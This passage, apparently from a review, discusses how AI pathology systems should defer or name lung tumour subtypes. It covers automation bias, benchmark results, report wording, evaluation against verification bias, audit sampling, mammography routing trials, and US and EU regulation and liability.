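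The evidence on who resists bad advice is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts with more professional experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. Studies in other fields disagree about the effect of time pressure, and some find that people rely less on automation when hurried. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical models that handle images and text, cites a study in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy. A laboratory should therefore not count on a training course to protect its pathologists from an overconfident report.

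### When the AI gives no answer

Withholding an answer seems to avoid these problems, and most calculations of its benefit assume the doctor then works as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Clinicians made diagnoses and treatment decisions with an AI that could withhold some of its predictions for a patient and give the others.

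In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding doubtful predictions undid part of the harm that wrong ones did to treatment decisions. But clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, and undertreated patients as a result. Jabbour and colleagues attribute these errors to how clinicians reacted to the missing prediction, because the errors did not depend on how well the AI chose what to withhold. One explanation they offer is that clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

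The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and of physicians, so the study cannot separate these possible causes. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the clinicians may have needed more training with the tool.

An AI system that names a tumour family but not the subtype gives partial information. If its report mentions adenocarcinoma but not squamous carcinoma, an oncologist may conclude that the system has excluded squamous carcinoma. The report should list the diagnoses that remain possible.

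The cost rule can include the risk that doctors misread a deferral, just as it includes the errors that remain after a test. This risk counts against withholding a subtype, so it lowers the confidence needed to name one. Raising that threshold would only give doctors more deferrals to misread.

None of these experiments compared giving doctors a numerical confidence, a short list of diagnoses and no answer for the same tumours. Jabbour and colleagues came closest to testing no answer, and Rosbach and colleagues came closest to testing a numerical confidence. The evidence for a short list is weaker, mainly that it includes the true diagnosis more often than a single diagnosis does.

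### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes images and written questions as input and answers in sentences, so it could write the whole report. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared pathologists with two general vision-language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one built for pathology, PathChat+. The benchmark has 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. Thirty-one pathologists, seven of them still in training, answered the same questions as the models on 115 of the cases.

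Each case came with low-resolution overviews of the slides, enlarged regions and up to six questions. One question asked whether a tumour was benign, malignant, in situ (cancer cells that have not yet invaded) or of uncertain behaviour. It applied to 224 tumours. The published percentages are consistent with 56 benign and 158 malignant tumours, which leaves ten that were in situ or of uncertain behaviour.

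| Model | Benign tumours called malignant | Malignant tumours called benign | Times it answered "in situ" or "uncertain" | Ancillary-test questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 33.5% | 21 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.9% | 29 | 83% |
| PathChat+ | 16.1% | 10.8% | 0 | 83% |

GPT-5 called about 53 of the 158 malignant tumours benign. On the 78 tumours that pathologists also classified, all three models confused benign with malignant more often than the pathologists did. When the pathologists misclassified a benign or malignant tumour, they more often chose "in situ" or "uncertain". Those answers would normally lead to more tests or closer follow-up, while confusing benign with malignant can lead to a needless operation or an untreated cancer.

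PathChat+ did not do significantly worse overall than the experts on this question (its agreement with the reference, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, and theirs was 0.78). It never answered "in situ" or "uncertain", so it misclassified all ten tumours in those categories, but ten were too few to affect its score much.

In this coding system, "uncertain" describes a tumour whose behaviour lies between benign and malignant, and a pathologist can be quite sure that a tumour belongs in that category. Some pathologists probably used the word to express doubt, but DALPHIN cannot separate the two meanings. A model that uses cautious labels more often does not necessarily use them in the right cases. The two labels were correct for at most ten tumours, but Gemini used them 29 times, so at least 19 of those uses were wrong.

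All three models date from 2025, and much stronger general models have come out since, so their error rates are probably out of date. The design of the benchmark limits it more, because a better model could score perfectly without ever showing that it can defer:

- Lems and colleagues included a case only if a pathologist could reach the final diagnosis from H&E slides or one other routine stain, periodic acid–Schiff. The right answer was therefore always available in the images.
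- For eight tumours, such as gastrointestinal stromal tumours, the H&E slide could not show whether the tumour was benign or malignant. Lems and colleagues left these out of the question on behaviour, though "this needs another test" would have been the right answer.
- They told the models to give one short answer. When a response from a model or a pathologist named several diagnoses, they normally kept only the first.
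- When a pathologist answered "unsure", they substituted a category at random, weighted by what the other readers had chosen. This affected few answers and moved the scores by 8% at most, but it leaves no credit for admitting doubt.

The 60 multiple-choice questions on ancillary tests are the most relevant here. They covered matters such as which test would confirm a diagnosis, how a tumour should stain and which gene changes it carries. Gemini and PathChat+ each got 50 right and GPT-5 got 45. With so few questions, the true rate for Gemini and PathChat+ could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. Across all types of multiple-choice question in the 115 shared cases, experts scored 84%, non-specialists 76% and the models 70% to 78%.

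These scores show that the models know a good deal about stains. But each question offered three to six answers, and its author had already decided that a test was relevant, whereas a system reading a biopsy has to notice for itself that the slide is not enough. Lems and colleagues also scored the models' answers to 67 open questions on ancillary tests by how closely the wording matched the reference. That score is a poor guide here because "positive for p40" and "negative for p40" differ by one word but point to different cancers.

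In one case, GPT-5 and Gemini rejected a multiple-choice question about an actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin, as inapplicable. They did so because both had already mistaken the lesion for something else and were confident in the wrong diagnosis. Both general models did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when they answered each one without seeing their earlier answers. The model trained to request tests, described under "Choosing which test to recommend", also risks carrying an early mistake forward because it lists diagnoses before it chooses tests.

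*OmniMed-Jev*, published in October 2026, cites two studies from that year which found that medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. The studies also found that the models' tendency to abstain is nearly unrelated to their accuracy, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better at abstaining at the right time. The paper also cites work showing that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions when a model is badly calibrated for them, even if its average calibration looks good. Rare tumours are an obvious example of such conditions.

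Slide classifiers do better on this point. In several of the studies described earlier, their high-confidence answers were much more accurate than the rest. The classifier could therefore supply the probabilities, a fixed rule would decide whether to name the subtype, and the language model, if the laboratory uses one, would only turn that decision into sentences. If the language model chose its own hedges, it would copy the hedging in human reports, which the surveys show is inconsistent.

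### Two reports on the lung biopsy

An overconfident report on the example biopsy need not sound bold:

> Non-small-cell lung carcinoma, consistent with adenocarcinoma (AI confidence 62%). Further immunohistochemistry may be considered. Clinical correlation advised.

This contains three hedges and would still mislead an oncologist. Nearly all doctors in the Jordanian survey would treat a patient on the phrase "consistent with", and Prieto and colleagues reserve it for certainty above 75%. The phrase also has a narrower use in lung cancer, where guidelines restrict "non-small cell lung carcinoma consistent with adenocarcinoma", as Jaber and colleagues note. Lung pathologists normally keep such wording for tumours without glands whose stains point to adenocarcinoma, so an oncologist could reasonably assume that the laboratory had already done the stains.

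The 62% does not fix this, because the reader cannot tell what the other 38% is. If most of it were spread over rare tumours, the next step would be different. "May be considered" leaves it unclear whether anyone should order the stains, and a doctor cannot tell from "clinical correlation" what to look for.

A sound report on the same biopsy could read:

> The H&E slide shows a poorly differentiated non-small-cell lung carcinoma. The subtype is still open, so treatment should not be chosen by subtype yet. Of 100 biopsies with scores like these, about 62 are adenocarcinoma, 33 are squamous carcinoma and 5 are something else. The tumour shows no glands, mucus or keratin, so the H&E slide cannot separate adenocarcinoma from squamous carcinoma. A new scan would not help, because the scan is clear and the tissue resembles the training slides. The next step is to stain two new sections for p40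 and TTF-1, and to cut reserve sections for gene tests in the same session. If TTF-1 is positive and p40 is negative, the tumour is about 98% likely to be adenocarcinoma. If p40 is positive and TTF-1 is negative, it is about 96% likely to be squamous carcinoma, and a NUT stain should be added if the patient is young or has never smoked. If both are positive or both are negative, which happens in about 1 biopsy in 10, the subtype stays open and a lung pathologist should review the slides before more tissue is cut.

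The tumour family comes first because it is the most certain finding from the slide, with a probability of 0.95. The line then lists the subtype as undetermined, since clinicians may read a blank as a negative finding. The warning about treatment is for doctors who would otherwise start treatment based on a subtype described as "probable".

The short list uses counts out of 100 instead of phrases such as "suspicious for", which doctors would have to interpret. Counts also show how likely the alternative is. The list keeps the five cases of "something else" because they include the tumours that the two stains can miss. The report should give exact figures only if the laboratory has checked the model's calibration on similar biopsies. Otherwise, it should list the subtypes in order of likelihood, without numbers.

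The reason for withholding tells the pathologist why the next step is a stain and not a new scan or an expert review.

If the report states in advance what each stain result would mean, a pathologist who has read "62 are adenocarcinoma" is less likely to explain away a positive p40. The last line also warns the treating doctor that the stains may not settle the question, so an unclear result will not look like a laboratory error.

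The pathologist should form an opinion of the slide before opening this report, because the model's figures would otherwise influence the first reading. Knowing that an AI answer is coming can also change that opinion, as happened in one case in the English prostate study, so the pathologist should still order the stain if they would have done so without the AI.

The oncologist needs less detail than the pathologist, because probabilities that help in choosing a stain could tempt an oncologist to choose a drug too early. Until the stains are ready, the signed report can name the tumour family, say that stains for the subtype are under way and give the date the result is due. This also fits the layered report format, in which the final line is completed after the tests.

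### The opposite fault

A developer who worries about overconfidence can make a system hedge on every case. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes hedging from properly stating uncertainty and defines a hedge as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". It advises radiologists not to hedge when the evidence is strong, and says hedging does not protect them from liability.

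Unnecessary hedges in a report lead to unnecessary tests. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a comparison in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after a report of "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after a report of a benign cyst. In pathology, a similar hedge about a clear adenocarcinoma could prompt extra tests that use up the tissue the patient needs for gene tests.

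Some of this doubt comes only from the wording. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, researchers reassessed the wording of scan reports against fixed levels of certainty without looking at the scans again. The share of reports that were indeterminate fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so imprecise language accounted for nearly a quarter of the indeterminate reports. The rest were still unclear, and firmer wording would have been wrong.

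Hedging on every case also makes a hedge useless as a warning. In the French lymphoma network, experts could treat a request for a second opinion as a sign that a case was doubtful because referring pathologists did not seek one for every case.

A report on a clear case should be short: "Adenocarcinoma with well-formed glands. No stain is needed to name the subtype." It should also ask whether the patient has had another adenocarcinoma, because the slide may not show whether the tumour started in the lung or spread there from another organ. Someone can check this in the medical record.

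## Testing whether deferral works in practice

A system can raise its accuracy on answered cases by declining the hard ones, so an evaluator has to report that accuracy alongside other figures. For example, a system that names the subtype for only the ten easiest biopsies in a thousand, and gets all ten right, is 100% accurate on the cases it answered but nearly useless, because the laboratory still has to stain the other 990.

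### Scoring a system that may decline

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 lung biopsies stained and reviewed by experts, who identify 580 adenocarcinomas, 340 squamous carcinomas and 80 other tumours. Two systems can each name adenocarcinoma, name squamous carcinoma or defer. Without the option to defer, each would name 820 tumours correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtypes named | 400 | 700 |
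| Wrong names (missed deferrals) | 8 (2% of names) | 21 (3% of names) |
| Cases deferred | 600 | 300 |
| Deferred although the first choice was right (needless deferrals) | 428 | 141 |
| Adenocarcinomas given the wrong name | 3 of 580 | 4 of 580 |
| Squamous carcinomas given the wrong name | 3 of 340 | 5 of 340 |
| Other tumours given a lung subtype | 2 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Total cost, with a stain at 1 and a wrong name at 20 | 760 | 720 |

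System A is 98% accurate on the cases it answers, and System B is 97% accurate. But A sends twice as many biopsies for staining, and at these costs B is slightly better. Both systems cost less than staining every biopsy, which would cost 1,000.

The results for each tumour type can reverse that verdict, which an evaluator who reported only the totals would miss. B gives a lung subtype to 12 of the 80 other tumours, and A to only 2. These 80 include cancers that have spread from another organ and rare types such as NUT carcinoma, for which a wrong name may do more harm than confusing the two common subtypes. If a wrong name in this group counts as more than 24, A has a lower total penalty than B.

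The count of needless deferrals should be interpreted carefully because it relies on hindsight. Of 100 patients like the one in the running example, about 62 have adenocarcinoma, the model's first choice. Deferring those 62 would count as needless, even though staining all 100 was the right decision. The count is useful for comparing systems that make similar numbers of errors, but developers should not aim for zero. A stricter version counts only the deferred cases that a panel of pathologists could have subtyped from the H&E slide alone.

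Evaluations of systems that recommend tests also need to measure the share of deferred cases that the recommended test settled, because a system can defer the right cases and still delay the diagnosis by asking for the wrong stain.

### Errors that nobody tests for

The comparison worked because the evaluator had stained every biopsy. In routine work, a laboratory stains the deferred cases but diagnoses many of the others from the H&E slide alone. Whether a case gets the reference test then depends on the system's own answer, which distorts the evaluation through verification bias.

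If a laboratory uses System B and stains only the cases it defers, the 21 wrong subtypes go into signed reports. A later comparison would show that the system's answers match the reports, because the pathologist accepted those answers and no stain contradicted them. The apparent error rate would be 0%, even with ten times as many patients.

Partial checking doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose B names the subtypes of 700 tumours and gets 3% wrong. Pathologists doubt 50 of the names, stain those tumours and find 10 errors. The error rate is 20% among the stained tumours and 1.4% if the laboratory divides by all 700. The laboratory cannot work out the true rate from either figure.

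Published studies have the same weakness. Articulate Pro, the English prostate study, used a final diagnosis that pathologists had made with the AI's help. The prospective Hetairos run included only cases that needed molecular testing, so it provides no evidence about tumours that pathologists had diagnosed without such testing.

### How many confident cases to test

The remedy is to stain a random sample of the cases in which the system named a subtype. The sample has to be random because pathologists would otherwise pick the odd-looking cases. It is best to draw it after the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, so that nobody reads the audited slides more carefully than the rest. The results can usually arrive before treatment starts.

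If the system's true error rate among named cases is 2%, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ audited cases is $1 - 0.98^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

so the laboratory needs 149 cases. If the system names 20 tumours a week and the laboratory audits one in five, this takes about 37 weeks.

Finding one error shows that errors happen but gives little information about how often. The laboratory would need about 750 cases to estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes fewer cases. As noted earlier, 59 cases without an error are enough, but a system with a true error rate of 2% would pass such an audit only 30% of the time. An audit of 234 cases that allows up to six errors supports an equally strong conclusion, and the same system would pass it about 80% of the time.

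Errors are more common just above the threshold, so a laboratory can audit those cases more heavily if it then weights the results by group size. Suppose 500 of 700 named cases lie far above the threshold and 200 lie just above it. The laboratory audits 100 from each group and finds one error in the first and six in the second. The estimated error rate is (500 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.06) / 700, or 2.4%. Without weighting, it would be 7 in 200, or 3.5%.

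The stains are also imperfect. In most series, 15% to 25% of lung adenocarcinomas lack TTF-1, far more than the 4% in the single-centre series used for the earlier stain calculations. If 20% lack it, an audit that relied on TTF-1 to check 149 true adenocarcinomas would show about 30 apparent errors even if the system had made none. An expert should therefore review every disagreement before anyone counts it as an error. Real errors that the stains miss are harder to find. For example, a NUT carcinoma that the system had called squamous would often stain like a squamous carcinoma with the usual two antibodies.

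### AI that routes mammograms

The strongest clinical evidence on AI that decides which cases doctors see comes from breast screening. Google DeepMind (2023) developed an early system, CoDoC, with Google Research. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model and does not need the images. It learns from the model's score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, and finds the score ranges in which the model was right more often than the doctors. It uses the model's answer for new cases in those ranges and sends the rest to doctors.

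On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers assess each examination and a further review settles disagreements. It missed cancers at the same rate and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. These results came from records, in what Google DeepMind calls a "hypothetical medical setting". The doctors had read ordinary lists of patients, and might have read differently if a machine had sent them only the difficult cases.

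MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested AI routing on new patients. In one group, AI sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The analysis covered 105,915 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without.

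The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI routing was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that criterion, but the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

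Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. So most of the extra cancers would not have become interval cancers during the study period. Some may have been dangerous tumours found early and others may never have harmed the patient, but sensitivity alone cannot distinguish between them.

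ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) has a title that overstates the trial's findings. Excluding luminal A, usually the least aggressive type, there were 43 interval cancers with AI and 59 without. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and a gap of that size could be chance. The article also mentions an earlier, better-established result from the trial, a 44% cut in screen reading.

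Two features of MASAI would suit tumour subtyping. The AI helped decide how many radiologists read each examination, but at least one always did. Similarly, a pathologist could read every slide while a subtyping system influenced only whether to stain it. The researchers also followed up the women whose examinations the AI had sent to a single reader, so its mistakes could be found.

Follow-up would be much less effective at revealing subtype errors. A missed breast cancer usually grows until somebody finds it. A squamous lung tumour treated as adenocarcinoma may simply respond poorly, as many correctly diagnosed tumours do, so nobody would have a reason to check the subtype. Audit stains therefore have to reveal these errors, as interval cancers did in Sweden. Sending a case to a second reader also differs from sending it for a stain, because a second radiologist may notice something the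 first overlooked, whereas a second pathologist would find no glands in the example biopsy.

A subtyping trial could be far smaller than a screening trial that counts interval cancers, because wrong subtypes are much more common. If 3% of patients received a wrong subtype with or without the system, about 900 patients per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than two percentage points. The laboratory could stain every biopsy in both groups and keep the results sealed until the pathologist had recorded a diagnosis and noted whether they would have ordered the stain. Every patient would then get a diagnosis checked by staining, and the trial would have no verification bias.

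### From a locked threshold to daily use

Before measuring performance, the developers should lock the system by fixing the model, the thresholds, the list of subtypes it may name and the tests it may recommend, and they should change nothing until the measurement is finished. Laboratories already follow this order for molecular tests. In the College of American Pathologists' podcast *Pathology Meets AI*, the molecular pathologist Larissa Furtado describes tuning on separate data, locking the configuration and then validating it. A deferral threshold is the same kind of cut-off that, she says, the college already requires laboratories to define for tests that give a positive or negative result.

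The next step is to run the locked system at hospitals that supplied no training slides and to report each hospital's results separately. A laboratory that adopts the system then repeats the check on its own cases. Matthew Hanna, who chairs the college's AI committee, says on the same podcast that vendors' claims do not replace this local check. The Pathologist recommends validating the scanner and the algorithm separately, because a combined test could miss a fault in either one. The scanner test covers focus, colour and compression, and the algorithm test compares its answers with confirmed diagnoses.

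A silent run follows, in which the system processes every new case but nobody who treats patients sees its answers. It reveals practical faults, such as a scan attached to the wrong patient. It also shows how often the system defers locally, and so how many extra stains to expect. A laboratory with 40 lung biopsies a week would have to stain six more each week if the system deferred 45% of them rather than 30%. The laboratory also needs to audit a random sample of confident cases during the silent run, or verification bias will affect the results from the start.

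Doctors don't see the system's output during a silent run, so the run cannot test how they will react to a missing answer. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that some will misread it. The first months after doctors start seeing the output therefore need closer checking than the silent run did.

After that, the laboratory monitors the system's deferral rate, which is the easiest figure to follow because it can be calculated without a reference diagnosis. If a laboratory processes 100 biopsies a week and normally defers 30%, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 100}$, or 4.6 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal would sound at about 44%. A rise to 45%, as happened with Hetairos at outside centres, would probably set it off within two weeks. A drift to 35% would rarely do so in any one week, but it would usually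 be detectable over 1,000 cases, where the standard deviation is 1.4 points.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner, stain supplier or software version has shifted the scores | The deferral rate jumps within days, across all tumour types | Rescan or restain stored cases and compare old and new scores |
| The system has become overconfident | The deferral rate falls, and audit stains contradict more of its names | Raise the threshold, then recalibrate on local cases |
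| The hospital's mix of tumours has changed | Stained and audited cases show different shares of each subtype, but slides still look familiar | Correct the probabilities for the new mix |
| Tumours outside the list are arriving | More slides fail the familiarity check, or more biopsies are negative for both stains | Send them for expert review |
| The WHO has changed a definition | Signed reports use names that are missing from the system's list | Sort the list again |
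| Pathologists have stopped checking | They almost never overrule the system, even when the audit finds errors | Ask them to record a diagnosis before seeing its answer |

A change in the definition of a tumour subtype is the easiest failure to miss, because the slides and scores stay the same and monitoring based on them won't detect it. Someone has to compare the system's list of subtypes with the current classification.

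Furtado leaves open when a software update is a small patch and when it calls for full revalidation. One practical way to decide is to keep a few hundred stored slides with confirmed diagnoses and run them through each new version. The laboratory should count the cases whose handling changes, because the overall deferral rate can mislead. If 20 of 300 cases move from named to deferred and another 20 move the other way, the rate is unchanged but 40 patients would have been handled differently.

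### What US rules require

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU rules set a maximum rate of missed deferrals. They regulate the system as a medical device or laboratory test and leave the manufacturer or laboratory to show that it performs as described.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images. It exempts some decision-support software, but only if the software does not process images and a professional can independently review its recommendations. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA publishes guidance on AI and clinical support software* concludes that most predictive AI in pathology therefore stays under FDA oversight, but that the FDA might enforce its rules less strictly for generative AI that gives a single recommendation without analysing images. A hospital could then face strict rules for its slide classifier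 and lighter ones for a language model that reads a written description of the slide and requests tests, although either can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

The FDA has not finished its general advice on AI devices, which covers what a manufacturer should submit and how to manage a device over its lifetime. The draft it published in January 2025 is marked "not final nor is it for implementation" (FDA, 2025). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. For generative AI, the FDA has so far issued a discussion paper that asks for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

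The FDA's guidance on updates to AI devices is final. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and then make the changes the plan covers without applying again, though other significant changes may need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A developer who expects to reset thresholds at each hospital should therefore include this in the plan. Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) describes a clearance with such a plan. The clearance covers a platform on which pathologists make diagnoses from digital slides, and it specifies the compatible scanner.

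The regulatory position is less certain for hospitals that build their own systems. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule extending its oversight to laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* restored the earlier text of the regulation. The law firm Haynes Boone says the agency will keep allowing such tests without clearance or approval.

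Laboratories must still validate these tests under CLIA, the federal law on clinical laboratories, and Hanna says this applies to AI too. But a slide classifier that runs on software from several sources may not fit the definition of a test made in one laboratory. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use.

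### What EU rules require

EU law treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a device falls into this category when it needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Such a system must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. The Act's requirements include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

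Those demands do not apply yet, and until they do, the device regulations are the main constraint. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, published in July 2026. The law also lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework, so a developer planning for 2028 cannot yet know exactly which documents it will need.

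### What professional bodies ask for

The College of American Pathologists accredits laboratories, so its checklists directly affect daily practice. The 2025 edition brings digital pathology into each laboratory's quality system. According to Path News Network (2025), the college's podcast, laboratories should monitor system availability, scanning failures and differences between readings from glass and from digital images. Newitt (2026) reports that the revision was partly meant to keep up with AI. This monitoring would help laboratories detect a failing scanner, but it would not show them when an AI system had named a subtype instead of deferring as it should have.

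The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) sets a stricter rule on scanning, requiring laboratories to validate that a digital image includes all the tissue visible on the glass slide. This matters for needle biopsies, where a skipped fragment could hold the only glands in the sample.

Standards for AI performance are less settled. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) noted that laboratories had no formal guidelines for verifying such systems, and proposed some. The Digital Pathology Association has also issued recommendations, in *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues). ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, wants the federal government to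 require continuing performance monitoring.

A laboratory can start an audit without a mandate. *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) summarises a guideline from the College of American Pathologists that calls for structured, documented and timely case review. Staining a random sample of the tumours that the AI system named confidently would fit into such a programme.

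### Who answers for a case that was not deferred

The College of American Pathologists' *Statement for the Record* (2025), written for a congressional hearing, says that AI systems cannot provide a medical diagnosis or be responsible for decisions in patient care, and that a physician must review and approve the result. CAP TODAY (2026) reports that the college repeated this to Congress in February 2026. In a CAP TODAY article about a laboratory that uses a prostate algorithm as a second look, a doctor there likewise says that pathologists still review every slide and "maintain full responsibility for the final diagnosis".

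Holding the signing pathologist responsible is a clear rule, but it puts a heavy burden on one person. Suppose the system gives a lung biopsy 0.97 for adenocarcinoma, the pathologist agrees and signs, and the tumour is squamous. The pathologist answers for the diagnosis professionally, but cannot see how often the system is wrong at 0.97, because most such cases never get a confirmatory stain. Only the laboratory can find that out, by auditing, and only the developer knows how it chose the threshold and which tumours it left out of the training data.

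The college's statement partly recognises this, saying that pathologists need the techniques and the authority to measure AI performance and respond to problems. ADLM adds that laboratories need enough information from developers to do so. It would therefore be reasonable for the pathologist to answer for the signed diagnosis, the laboratory director for local validation and the audit, and the developer for the accuracy of its stated performance and limits. Who pays compensation, however, depends on national law.

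This division works only if someone can trace the error through the records. For each named case, the laboratory should store the model version, the threshold, the probabilities, the pathologist's own first diagnosis and whether the case was in the audit sample. If the squamous tumour is identified a year later, these records will show whether the pathologist overlooked visible keratin, the laboratory had stopped auditing, or the developer's threshold was too low.
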